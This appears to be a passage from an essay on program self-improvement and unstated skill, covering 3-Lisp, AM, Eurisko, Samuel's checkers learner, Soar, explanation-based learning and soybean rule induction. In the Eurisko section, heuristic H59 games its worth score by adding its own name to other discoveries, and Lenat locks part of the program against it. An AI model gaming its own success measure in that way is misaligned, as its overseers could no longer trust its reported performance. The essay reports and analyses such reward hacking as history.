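Smith distinguishes between being made of representations and having access to them, much as Cummins separates executing a rule from representing it. Smith sees no more reason to expect an ordinary program to inspect its own symbols than a camera to photograph its own shutter. Reflective languages were designed to give programs this access.

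Access to a program's parts still doesn't reveal what they are for. When Smith built 3-Lisp, he had a working version within a few weeks of deciding to study reflection in Lisp. He then spent the rest of the year working intensively to explain in plain English why it worked as it did, which he estimated took about ten times as much work as building it. He concluded that the principles that make a program coherent often aren't encoded in the program. His own theory of what 3-Lisp's symbols stood for was tacit at first, even though he had written the code, and another program reading that code would have been no better able to state the theory.

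So a program can read and change a part of itself without a description of what that part contributes. The five-step argument depends on treating access and description as the same. Maes's examples support step 2 if "describes" means "gives access to", since a program can't discard a continuation if nothing in its self-representation stands for one. But step 4 doesn't follow on this meaning, because a program with access to all its code outside a small kernel also has access to the code behind its unstated skills.

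Step 4 follows only if "describes" means that the program has a description of what the part contributes to its skill, not just access to the part. But then step 2 is false, because a program can deliberately change a part without having such a description. Suppose the chess program that brings its queen out early because of how it scores moves has a metarule that changes one scoring number at a time, runs 100 games between the new version and the old one, and keeps the change if the new version wins more often. When the metarule lowers the credit for aggression, the program may stop bringing its queen out early. It would then have used its self-representation to change a habit it has no term for.

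One could reasonably call this blind tinkering rather than deliberate change. If "deliberate" covers only changes that a program makes because it understands their purpose, step 2 becomes true more or less by definition. But the argument still fails, because step 4 is about self-improvement of every kind, and tinkering can improve a program.

Without a description, the program loses mainly speed. If it has 300 scoring numbers, trying each one a little higher and a little lower takes 600 trials of 100 games each, or 60,000 games. A description that connected the wandering queen with the credit for aggression would reduce this to 200 games. The difference grows if the habit depends on two numbers that the program has to change together. There are 44,850 pairs, each with four combinations of higher and lower, so testing them all would take about 18 million games. Even 100 games per trial are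 too few to detect a small improvement reliably. A computer can play many games of chess against itself, but a car learning to brake this way would risk a skid in each trial.

A program also has to use its access at the right time. In some of the languages Maes describes, the interpreter starts the metalevel automatically at fixed points. TEIRESIAS reflects whenever it takes up a new goal. Soar, another rule-based system, reflects when its reasoning gets stuck, but a bad habit may never get a program stuck. The chess program always finds a move and the car always finds a braking rule, so a metalevel that ran only at an impasse would not change either habit.

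Adjusting existing parts is least likely to help when the program lacks a distinction it needs. Smith's *Computational Reflections* (2026) gives the example of a course that the philosopher John Haugeland once taught and in which he was also a student. Suppose a university's software identifies students by student number and instructors by personnel number. If asked whether the instructor is one of the students, it may answer no because the two numbers differ. When it assigns a classroom, it may count him twice and request one chair too many.

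Reading every line of the code wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the numbers really are different. Smith complains that computer science leaves the relation between such symbols and the world to programmers' tacit understanding. A metalevel could subtract a chair whenever somebody complained, much as the driving program kept lowering its speeds, but it would then provide too few chairs for courses whose instructors weren't also students. To get the number of chairs right in general, the software would need a term for saying that two records are about the same person, and a way to find out when they are.

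## AM and Eurisko: skill held in the choice of representation

The university software in Smith's example could not add the term it lacked, but Douglas Lenat's program AM spent most of its running time adding terms. Starting from elementary set theory, it defined new mathematical concepts until it ran out of good ones. Its successor, Eurisko, could also rewrite the heuristics that guided it. Both programs are useful for testing the five-step argument because Lenat published an unusually frank account of why they worked and where they stopped.

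### How AM worked

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that began with 115 concepts, such as union, deletion and equality, and contained nothing about numbers or proof. Each concept was a frame, a data structure with about 25 named slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on. Most slots were empty. The definition slot held code in Lisp, the language AM was written in, that tested whether something was an example of the concept.

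AM used about 250 heuristics to fill the empty slots and to decide when to create a new concept. When AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic created a task to generalise it, with the reason that "a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting". AM kept hundreds of such tasks on an agenda, ranked by the strength of their reasons. It took the top task, ran the heuristics stored with the concepts involved, and went back to the agenda. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, calls this "the whole control structure".

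AM could therefore read and edit its definitions, but it couldn't edit its heuristics.

### From equal lists to numbers

AM's most important discovery was a version of the whole numbers. It began when AM looked for collections that were equal to each other and found very few, so the heuristic about rare concepts put "generalise equality" on the agenda. A simplified definition of equality for lists shows what generalising it could involve:

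```
EQUAL(x, y) =
    x and y are both empty
    OR (neither is empty
        AND first(x) = first(y)
        AND EQUAL(rest(x), rest(y)))
```

A program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match, removing those items, and repeating the test on the rest. If an edit deletes the check on first items, the program removes an item from each list without comparing them. Given (a b c) and (x y z), it empties both lists at the same time and returns true. Given (a b c) and (x y), it empties the second list first and returns false. The edited definition means "has the same length as", although nothing in the edit refers to length. Deleting the repetition step instead gives "begins with the same item", which is also a sensible concept.

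AM then applied an operation called CANONIZE to equality and same length. Ken Haase, who rebuilt Lenat's programs at MIT, explains the step in Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*. CANONIZE looks for a function f that makes two lists equal exactly when they have the same length:

same-length(x, y) ↔ equal(f(x), f(y))

The function AM found replaces every item with the symbol T, so (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). Collections made only of Ts work like tally marks, and Lenat named them "Numbers". When AM restricted its existing operations to these collections, it got arithmetic. For example, joining (T T) to (T T T) gives (T T T T T).

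Multiplication followed. One heuristic advised looking at the inverse of an interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another advised looking at whatever gives extreme results, which led to numbers with as few divisors as possible. Seven has two divisors, while twelve has six. AM had arrived at the primes, and by restricting addition to primes it went on to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. (Haase credits the primes to a different heuristic, which noticed that some factorisations are pairs.)

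Lenat contributed more than a name to AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM's starting concepts included bags, collections in which an item can occur more than once. In a set, three Ts would become one, leaving nothing to count. Lenat later wrote that the discovery had little significance, because bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

### The fit between Lisp and mathematics

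In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. According to the journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, and AM started producing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets rather than for number theory. He added some better ones by hand, and the share rose slightly.

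Lenat and Brown took a different view, that the representation of concepts has a "crucial and unique role". In his paper on Eurisko, Lenat writes that AM was really exploring the space of short Lisp programs. Because Lisp has its roots in mathematics, common mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, and a small change to one of them often produces another. AM defined a set of sets, for instance, as a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout would give the definition of a list of lists. But as AM built new definitions out of old ones, they grew from two lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit then mostly produced rubbish.

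If this is right, part of AM's competence came from how well its language fit its subject, and none of its 250 heuristics described that fit. AM could access all of the definitions it edited, but it had no representation of why editing them tended to work, or that the edits would stop working as the definitions got longer. Lenat didn't know this either when he wrote the thesis, and he later said that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

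A better vocabulary would have helped AM a little. If it had recorded the length of each definition alongside the worth of whatever it made from that definition, it could have found that edits to long definitions rarely produce anything valuable. That would have given it a reason to stop making those edits, but it still would not have had a way to write shorter definitions.

### The same edits applied to heuristics

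Lenat first planned for Eurisko to treat heuristics as another kind of concept and let them modify each other. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he reports. Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and either could hold more than a page of Lisp.

Suppose line 5 of a sixty-line heuristic checks that a concept has at least two examples, and line 40 compares the first two. Nothing on line 5 shows that line 40 depends on it. Deleting the check is the same sort of edit that turned "equality" into "same length", but here it makes the heuristic apply more often and then fail at line 40 whenever a concept has only one example.

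Length can't be the whole explanation, because very short rules can break in the same way. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives three one-line rules for cleaning up chemical spills, which prescribe lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace "lime" with "lye" in all three. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where lime was only there to neutralise the acid. The rule for sulphuric acid fails because lime also turns that acid into an insoluble compound that settles out, while the compound formed with lye dissolves. The edit goes wrong because the rule leaves out the reason for using lime. Lenat's solution in this example is to store a justification with each rule, so that the program can check where a substitution is safe.

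### Eurisko's named slots

Lenat split the heuristics' two large slots, IF and THEN, into many small ones. He noticed, for example, that many heuristics printed a message near the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, defined once what it did, and moved the printing commands into it. After several years of this, no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN slot, and the average piece of Lisp in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Each slot also had a known job. For example, an entry under ThenDefineNewConcepts would create concepts in a standard format and should take about ten seconds for each one. Editing a heuristic now often produced a usable one.

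The slots also let Eurisko record what it learned about editing. In one run it replaced AND with OR in the slot for heuristic H12's quick preliminary test of relevance. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It eventually kept a rule against replacing AND with OR in any If slot, and a variant of a rule against generalising the preliminary test. The second rule has to refer to the preliminary test by name, and a heuristic with a single IF slot has no name for it.

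Lenat had made it possible for heuristics to mention something that none of them had described before. He even wrote some of the diagnosis into the program, including a rule that Eurisko should try to divide any kind of slot that held three times as many entries as the average. While Eurisko was designing three-dimensional circuits, the Parts slot filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, and the program replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. Lenat reports one new kind of slot for about every seven new heuristics.

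Theory relativity therefore didn't confine Eurisko to its starting terms. But the new terms in this case marked a difference already visible in its records, since gates and doped regions had recognisably different formats. The driving program could have gained a term for tightening curves in the same way only if its records already contained some trace of the curve. The larger step, from IF and THEN to dozens of slots, began with Lenat working out why years of attempts had failed.

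Eurisko was less successful at improving other parts of itself. It had descriptions of about half its own functions and could search its code for places to swap one Lisp test for a faster one. This occasionally helped, but most swaps were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat had also represented the program's control structure explicitly so that Eurisko could improve it, but Eurisko's changes to it "always resulted in bugs".

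Another heuristic, H59, reached almost the maximum worth of 999 by looking for valuable new conjectures and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers. The heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally made a small part of the program unmodifiable. Its purpose was to keep the program's measure of success meaningful, whereas Maes's unmodifiable kernel exists to keep a system running.

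Eurisko's results in AM's own field were disappointing. During about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to either subject, although Lenat had built Eurisko to remedy the lack of such heuristics. He suggested that mathematicians had already exhausted the field, or that he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

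### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks, such as weapons, armour and damage. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships with huge guns, similar to those most human players brought to the tournament.

Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted the result and the records of earlier battles, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them against each other. The changes were random at first, but the program gradually settled on more and smaller ships with thicker armour. It also formed a general rule that the best choice in this game is usually near an extreme but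 not at it.

After 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's count, some 10,000 battles, the fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. It also had one tiny, very agile ship, which Eurisko added after a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle because nothing could hit it. The fleet won the American championship in 1981, the first time Lenat had played. The organisers changed the rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

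Much of Eurisko's success came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought the program benefited from having no common sense about warfare, because human designers kept applying assumptions that hold for real navies.

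Lenat also took a large part in the search. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. He reports no Traveller run without his culling, so the split is only his impression.

The victories are hard to reconcile with step 5, since the fleets beat experienced players and were clearly better than competent. But the system that improved included Lenat as well as Eurisko. The judgment he used to favor some heuristics and delete others was not in the program, and he may not have been able to state all of it. Traveller also resembles chess in that its rulebooks contain everything that can affect the outcome.

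### Other explanations of AM

Some researchers doubted that anyone could tell from the published accounts why AM worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of impressive AI programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". They found places where Lenat's thesis didn't match the program. Lenat conceded much of this. The thesis lists 243 heuristics, but the code combined many of them, leaving about 150 by his count, some very large. He defended his description of the control structure, and said the obscure parts, which wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, were central to how AM worked.

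CANONIZE is an example of the mismatch. As described, it works on any two suitable predicates, but Haase found that it could recognise only a handful of patterns, produced by simple changes to lists such as reordering or deleting items. He also found that AM used it successfully only once, to get numbers. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Lenat had built this crucial step in, whether or not he meant to.

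Haase's own explanation is that a fixed stock of terms allows only a limited number of simple combinations, so a program can keep discovering things only if it uses each round's new concepts as material for the next. CANONIZE stopped this cycle because it produced collections of Ts, which had no further structure it could work on. It also never represented the class of all three-item lists. Lenat connected (T T T) with that class by calling it a number. In Haase's program Cyrano, the corresponding operation creates the class itself and carries existing operations over to it, so that joining lists becomes adding numbers. Haase expected Cyrano to find structure among the numbers too, but as of 1987 it had not done so.

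In an earlier memo also titled *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) calls Lenat and Brown's diagnosis correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting definitions and divisors were five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. In his view, the concepts AM defined along the way were what marked these results as interesting.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, proposed a fourth explanation of AM's success and failure in *Lenat's AM program* (1987), a message to an AI mailing list. He pointed out that Lenat had already given three. The thesis credited the heuristics, the paper with Brown credited the representation, and a 1987 paper with Feigenbaum said that such programs ultimately fail because they lack the vast common knowledge that people share. Dietterich thought AM's operations for creating concepts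 happened to generate a space full of interesting mathematics, so trying them all would have worked nearly as well as following heuristics. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operations had rediscovered multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without editing any definitions. He complained that nobody had rigorously tested Lenat's three explanations, and said he was running an experiment to test his own.

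Lenat says that AM typically worked by modifying Lisp definitions, but Dietterich says it hardly ever did. If Dietterich is right, the fit between Lisp and mathematics explains little. AM's skill would still be unnamed, because none of its heuristics described why its concept-creating operations suited mathematics. Either way, AM fits the reading of step 4 on which a program has a skill that its metalevel can't describe. Explanations that attribute AM's decline to missing heuristics or missing common knowledge fit the other reading, on which the program lacks the skill. Both readings could be true of AM, since whatever made its early edits succeed need not be what it lacked later.

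Some of this can now be tested. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that in November 2023 a programmer known as White_Flame found the source code of both programs in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. Lenat's Eurisko already runs again in a modern version of Interlisp. If somebody gets AM running too, they could count how often it edits a definition and how many of those edits produce anything useful. Working out how much Eurisko contributed to the Traveller fleet would be harder, because it would also require a record of what Lenat deleted each morning.

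## Symbolic programs that improved without describing their skill

AM and Eurisko improved themselves by editing structures they could read, and they did badly where those structures left out something important. The five-step argument holds only if every program has to improve this way.

Maes nearly makes the same assumption. She argues that learning techniques can't solve the problem of incomplete and inconsistent knowledge, because what a system learns will be imperfect too. She concludes that the system has to reason explicitly about its limitations. This is sensible advice for coping with limitations that never go away, but a system can get much better at a task while its knowledge remains imperfect.

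To improve, a program needs something that can vary, a measure of the results, and a way to keep the variations that do well. It doesn't need a description of the skill. The driving program's snapshot routine had adjustable numbers, a signal from each skid, and a store for the new values, so it met all three requirements. That routine was hypothetical, but Arthur Samuel of IBM had completed a real program of this kind by 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

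### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play in checkers (draughts) would take about 10²¹ centuries. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards from them, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

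Apart from a term for the lead in pieces, the score was a weighted sum of 16 features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each feature *f* measures how far one side is ahead on some property of the board, such as the number of squares it can move to. Each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts, and whether it counts for or against.

To learn the weights, the program needed some measure of whether a score was right. Samuel relied on search, because looking ahead makes even a crude scoring rule more reliable. If the program is about to lose a piece, the search will find the loss even when none of the features reflects it. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given the board on its previous turn with the score that search now produced, and treated the difference as an error in the earlier score.

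Take just two features, mobility (the squares a side can move to) and centre control (its men on eight central squares). Suppose mobility has a weight of 4 and centre control a weight of 2. At its previous turn, the program was 3 ahead on mobility and 2 behind in the centre:

4 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = 8

The search now leads to a position in which it is 1 behind on mobility and 2 behind in the centre:

4 × (−1) + 2 × (−2) = −8

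The earlier position was 16 points worse than its score indicated. Mobility had raised that score and centre control had lowered it, so mobility should count for less and centre control for more.

Samuel's program made such changes gradually. For each feature it kept a running correlation, between −1 and 1, of how well the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of the error. In the simplest case, each new result moved the correlation one-sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the signs matched and towards −1 if they didn't. Here a mismatch would lower mobility's correlation from 0.40 to 0.3125, and a match would raise centre control's from 0.20 to 0.25. Suppose each weight is ten times the correlation (Samuel actually used powers of two). The weights become 3.125 and 2.5, and the two positions score 4.375 and −8.125. The gap between them has shrunk from 16 to 12.5, although the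 program has no representation of why mobility was misleading.

Samuel also tested whole sets of weights by having two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Only Alpha changed its weights during the game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha received three black marks for losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments had trapped it in a poor strategy.

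This measure had a loophole. A program could make its earlier and later scores agree perfectly by scoring positions only by the number of squares on the board, which never changes. Samuel closed it by including the lead in pieces in the score as a term the program could not alter. If he had given that term the wrong sign, he wrote, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. Like Lenat with Eurisko, he had to keep part of the program fixed so that its measure of success stayed meaningful.

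### What the program could not vary

The program used 16 features from a list of 38 and kept the rest in reserve. After each move, it put a mark against the feature with the weakest correlation. A feature that collected enough marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. The program could change which features it used, how much each one counted and whether each counted as good or bad, but it couldn't add new features to the original 38.

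In the first series of tests, Samuel started the program with an arbitrary choice of features, all weighted equally. It played extremely poorly for seven games. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its programmer in eight to ten hours of machine time. But after 28 games, his program still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner where the lone king can shuttle back and forth. He thought this way of learning worked best when the consequences of a move showed up soon, and winning that ending takes many moves.

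If two positions have the same value on every feature, they will get the same score whatever the weights are, though looking ahead may reveal a difference between them. The driving program had the same problem with tightening curves, but here the missing term would belong to the part that plays the game, so giving the program a better description of itself wouldn't supply it.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that this kind of learning had soon approached a plateau set by the man-made list of features. He had made no progress in getting the program to generate its own features, but he did find a better way to combine the existing ones. A weighted sum gives control of the back row the same value regardless of who controls the centre. Samuel replaced it with tables that had a separate entry for each combination of values in a small group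 of features. Further tables combined the results, and together the tables stored 10,000 to 20,000 numbers.

The program filled in the tables by going through games between masters and counting which combinations their moves led to. It could read each entry, but no entry was a rule for playing checkers. Samuel tested how highly the program ranked the master's move among all the available moves when it looked ahead only if captures were pending. On his scale, 1 meant that it always ranked the master's move above all the others, and 0 meant that it ranked as many moves level with or above the master's as below it. The weighted sum stopped improving at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the tables reached 0.48 after about 173,000.

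The improved program did not reach master level. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his postal games against a version that used a weighted sum, though he drew a hurried game over the board. Samuel expected the tables to do much better, but he admitted that they didn't in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), his unpublished epilogue to the two papers. Even players below master level found the program's weaknesses and steered it into positions it handled very badly.

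### Whether masters supplied the rules

Dreyfus and Dreyfus present Samuel's checkers program as one of the best expert systems ever built. They write that Samuel got heuristic rules from checkers masters and programmed a computer to follow them. If this were true, the program would show stated knowledge reaching its limit rather than learning without a description.

Samuel's papers don't support the view that his checkers program got its skill from experts' explicit descriptions. In 1959 he wrote that he had "consistently resisted" the temptation to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of playing techniques. Many of the features it used to evaluate positions were loosely based on ones that experts use, but he found others more or less by accident, and the program learned the weights. By 1967 he had also consulted some of the best players in the world about the list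 of features, but found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". The program did learn a great deal from masters' games, but it used them as examples.

The Dreyfuses' description better fits what Samuel planned to do later. In the epilogue, he calls it a grievous omission that the program never had access to the experts' thought processes or to the weights they gave different properties of the board, and he promises a way to correct this. The Dreyfuses report that he was still bringing in expert players for help.

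Samuel's experience with the experts supports step 1. He also remarked that the better the player, the more confused and intuitive their approach seemed to an onlooker. The program's final level is about what we would expect from step 5, since Samuel told an interviewer that it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. But he attributed the plateau to the list of features and the way the program combined them. He never found a way for the program to extend the list, so nobody knows how far the same method would have gone with better features.

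### Learning from one's own reasoning

Soar, the rule-based system that reflects when its reasoning gets stuck, learns by a method called chunking. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) contrast it with programs that learn by deliberately devising changes to themselves, such as AM and Eurisko. Chunking is a fixed mechanism that does no complex problem solving. Its name comes from the same psychological research as the chunks of chess masters.

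Suppose Soar is solving a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. Its rules propose several tiles to slide into the gap but don't determine which is best. This is called an impasse, and Soar responds by setting up a subgoal to find out which move to prefer. It tries each move and finds that one puts a tile in its final position. Chunking then turns the result into a new rule: IF a tile next to the gap belongs in the gap, THEN prefer to slide that tile. The rule includes only the facts that the reasoning used, so it also applies when the other tiles are in different places. The next time such a choice comes up, the rule fires and there is no impasse.

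Explanation-based learning works in much the same way, but it starts from a training example. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, discusses a program that judges whether it is safe to stack one object on another. Suppose it knows that an object's weight is its volume times its density, and that a lighter object is safe on a heavier one. Its training example has object *a* (volume 3, density 2) on top of object *b* (volume 5, density 4). It proves that this is safe, because *a* weighs 6 and *b* weighs 20. It then keeps the structure of the proof and drops the particular numbers:

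x is safe on y if volume(x) × density(x) < volume(y) × density(y)

From then on, the program can apply this one test without going through the proof. But it could already have worked out the answer for any pair of objects, including the pair in the example, so the example only showed which proof was worth saving.

### What it takes to gain knowledge

Dietterich built a taxonomy of learning programs on this difference. He judges what a program knows by what it would do if it had unlimited time and memory before each action. If its actions under those conditions later change, it has gained knowledge, which he calls knowledge-level learning. If it only reaches the same actions sooner, it has done symbol-level learning. Chunking by itself does only symbol-level learning, and so does the stacking program.

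He shows that knowledge-level learning requires input from outside. Cut a program off from its surroundings and let it compute for as long as it likes. It will draw every conclusion that its data and procedures allow, and it will draw the same ones if it starts again next year. (A genuine source of randomness counts as an input.)

Some programs draw only conclusions that follow logically from the information they have, while others go beyond the evidence. If a program of the first kind has stored the fact that all men are mortal and is told that Homer is a man, it can deduce that Homer is mortal. ID3, a program of the second kind that learns from classified examples, might be given one red thing labelled pretty and one black thing labelled ugly and conclude that all red things are pretty. What it learns depends partly on a built-in preference, in this case for the simplest rule that fits.

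LEAP, a program for designing computer chips, could acquire an expert's unstated judgement this way. It used explanation-based learning to extract general rules from designers' choices, and could prove that each rule led to a legal design. It also preferred the steps it had seen to other legal ones, on the assumption that the designers had chosen well, so they didn't have to say what made a design good. Dietterich counts this preference as new knowledge.

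Whether a program gains knowledge also depends on where one draws its boundary. Dietterich's example is LEX, which solves integration problems in calculus and learns when each technique is worth trying. The whole program gains no knowledge, because it could always have found the solutions by trying everything. But its collection of advice, considered as a separate system, does gain knowledge, because it started empty.

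The same reasoning applies to Samuel's program, which Dietterich doesn't discuss. The rules of checkers determine the best move in every position, and the program already had the rules and a way to search, so with unlimited time it would have played perfectly without any training.

| What learns | Where the change comes from | Does it gain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Soar, by chunking alone | Its own reasoning about subgoals | No |
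| The stacking program | Its own theory, guided by an example | No |
| LEAP | Designers' choices, plus the assumption that they were good | Yes |
| ID3 | Classified examples, plus a preference for simple rules | Yes |
| Samuel's whole program | Search, self-play and masters' games | No |
| Its scoring rule alone | The results of search, and masters' moves | Yes |

Dietterich's limit therefore differs from the one in step 4. ID3 gains knowledge without describing its own skill, and a program with a complete description of itself can't gain any if it has no input. His limit also doesn't help much in telling a competent player from an expert, because by his definition a program could go from a terrible first game of checkers to world champion without gaining knowledge. The definition matters more for driving, where a program can't work out which ramps are slippery by computation alone.

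### Correct rules that slow a program down

Saving the results of past reasoning sometimes makes a program slower. Steven Minton noticed this in PRODIGY, a planning program that used explanation-based learning to write rules about which options to try first. The program has to check at every step which rules apply. As the number of rules grows, checking them can take more time than they save. This is called the utility problem.

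According to Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, the total benefit of a rule must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. For a single rule, the average gain per step is:

gain = (time saved when it applies × how often it applies) − time to check it

Suppose a rule takes 5 milliseconds to check at each step and saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, which happens at one step in 50. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per step, less than the time spent checking it, so the program runs faster without the rule, even though the rule is always correct.

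A proof that a rule is correct doesn't contain these numbers. The frequency depends on which problems the program is given, and the time needed to check a rule depends on how the program checks it. PRODIGY therefore used training problems to estimate how much time each rule would take to check and how much it would save, and used the estimates to decide which rules to keep. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a replacement for PRODIGY's method, reports that the learned rules could still make the planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning. The paper attributes this to two shortcuts: PRODIGY used a single example to estimate some features of the problems it would face, and it evaluated each rule as if the others didn't affect it. The proposed replacement uses statistics to estimate whether a rule is worth keeping.

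*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes individual rules that take so much computation to match that they slow the system down significantly. Learned rules can also make the answers worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, point out that a program may accept the solution its learned rules provide and so miss a better one that its original reasoning would have found. If the learned rule always applies before that reasoning can run, extra computing time won't help, and by Dietterich's test the program has lost knowledge.

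The utility problem suggests that even when a program can state a skill explicitly, the description isn't enough for it to improve. PRODIGY's rules were fully explicit, and it had proved them correct, but it had to measure their effects in use to determine whether they helped.

### Rules that nobody reasoned out

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed programs called classifier systems that improve a set of rules by trial and selection. Each rule's condition is a string of symbols. For driving, three symbols might represent whether the road is wet, whether it is dark and whether the car is going fast, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and # for either. The condition 1#1 then matches a fast car on a wet road, whether or not it is dark.

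Every rule has a numerical strength. Rules that match the current situation bid for control in proportion to their strength, and the winner transfers the amount of its bid from its own strength to the rules that acted just before it and made its action possible. Rewards from outside add to the strength of the rules in control at the time. Over many trials, these transfers pass credit back to early actions that led to a later reward, which Samuel's program had trouble doing.

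The system also makes new rules by copying strong ones and exchanging parts between them. If it cuts 11# (wet and dark) and ##1 (fast) after the first symbol and swaps the ends, one of the results is 1#1 (wet and fast). The new rule replaces a weak one and survives if it gains enough strength. The system doesn't need a reason to expect that speed matters on wet roads. It can find combinations that no programmer listed, but only of the three things it can detect. It would therefore do no better than the original driving program on curves that tighten.

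### The version of step 4 that survives

Step 4 is still true of deliberate improvement in the strict sense, where a program changes a part of itself because its description of that part gives it a reason to. Such a program can't correct a habit that its description doesn't cover. But some forms of self-improvement can improve skill that a program doesn't describe. Samuel's program improved its judgement of positions, though neither Samuel nor the masters he consulted could have told it the right weights.

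These programs are weaker evidence against step 5. Samuel's program was no match for the world champion, and chunking and explanation-based learning only save what a program could already work out. The programs show that the inference from step 3 to step 5 is invalid, but a learning program might still stop improving once it is competent for other reasons.

One such reason is that its features don't capture what matters. If the snapshot routine's camera pointed at the dashboard, the car could skid a thousand times and learn only to drive more slowly everywhere.

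## Turning unstated skill into stated rules

According to step 3 of the argument, a symbolic program can represent about itself only what someone, or the program itself, has stated. Someone other than the expert can do the stating. Feigenbaum's engineers worked through a physiologist's cases and wrote rules that no physiologist had dictated. If outsiders or learning programs can do this generally, a program could inspect and edit a skill that its original owner could never describe.

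### Diagnosing soybeans

Michalski, Davis and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether a computer could take over the engineers' part. Their paper, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describes PLANT/ds, a program that diagnosed 17 diseases from 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. They gave it two alternative sets of rules. They wrote one set from plant pathologists' own descriptions of how they reach a diagnosis. A learning program produced the other by working out general rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

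The pathologists' rules divide the signs of a disease into significant ones, which supply 80 per cent of its score, and confirmatory ones, which supply 20 per cent. In one example, a grower reports abnormal leaves with mildew on their upper surface in August, when rainfall and temperature are normal. All the significant signs of powdery mildew are present. Of its two confirmatory signs, the temperature fits but the rainfall should have been lower:

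score = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Downy mildew, which grows on the lower surface, scores 0.79. The program therefore names powdery mildew first and offers downy mildew as an alternative.

On 340 cases, the two sets of rules performed as follows:

| Result | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease named first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease named first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
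| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but often ranked another one above it. This suggests that the pathologists had named the relevant signs but had not conveyed how much each should count. The researchers may be partly at fault, because they assumed the same 80–20 split for every disease.

Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, cite an earlier soybean test from 1976, in which an expert's handwritten rules were 83 per cent accurate and learned rules were more than 99 per cent accurate. They use "subarticulate" for experts like this, who can supply good examples but not equally good rules. (Michie was a director of a company that sold rule-learning software.) They also concede that no rule can be more powerful than the language that describes the cases, and in PLANT/ds people chose the descriptors.

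The soybean comparison is hard to check because the public data differ from the data in the original study. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on an analysis by Marion Edwards, who had tried the pathologists' rules on the public data and couldn't reproduce the published results.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Expert chick sexers tell male from female chicks on the day they hatch, but they say that in many cases they have no idea how they do it (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*). A sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

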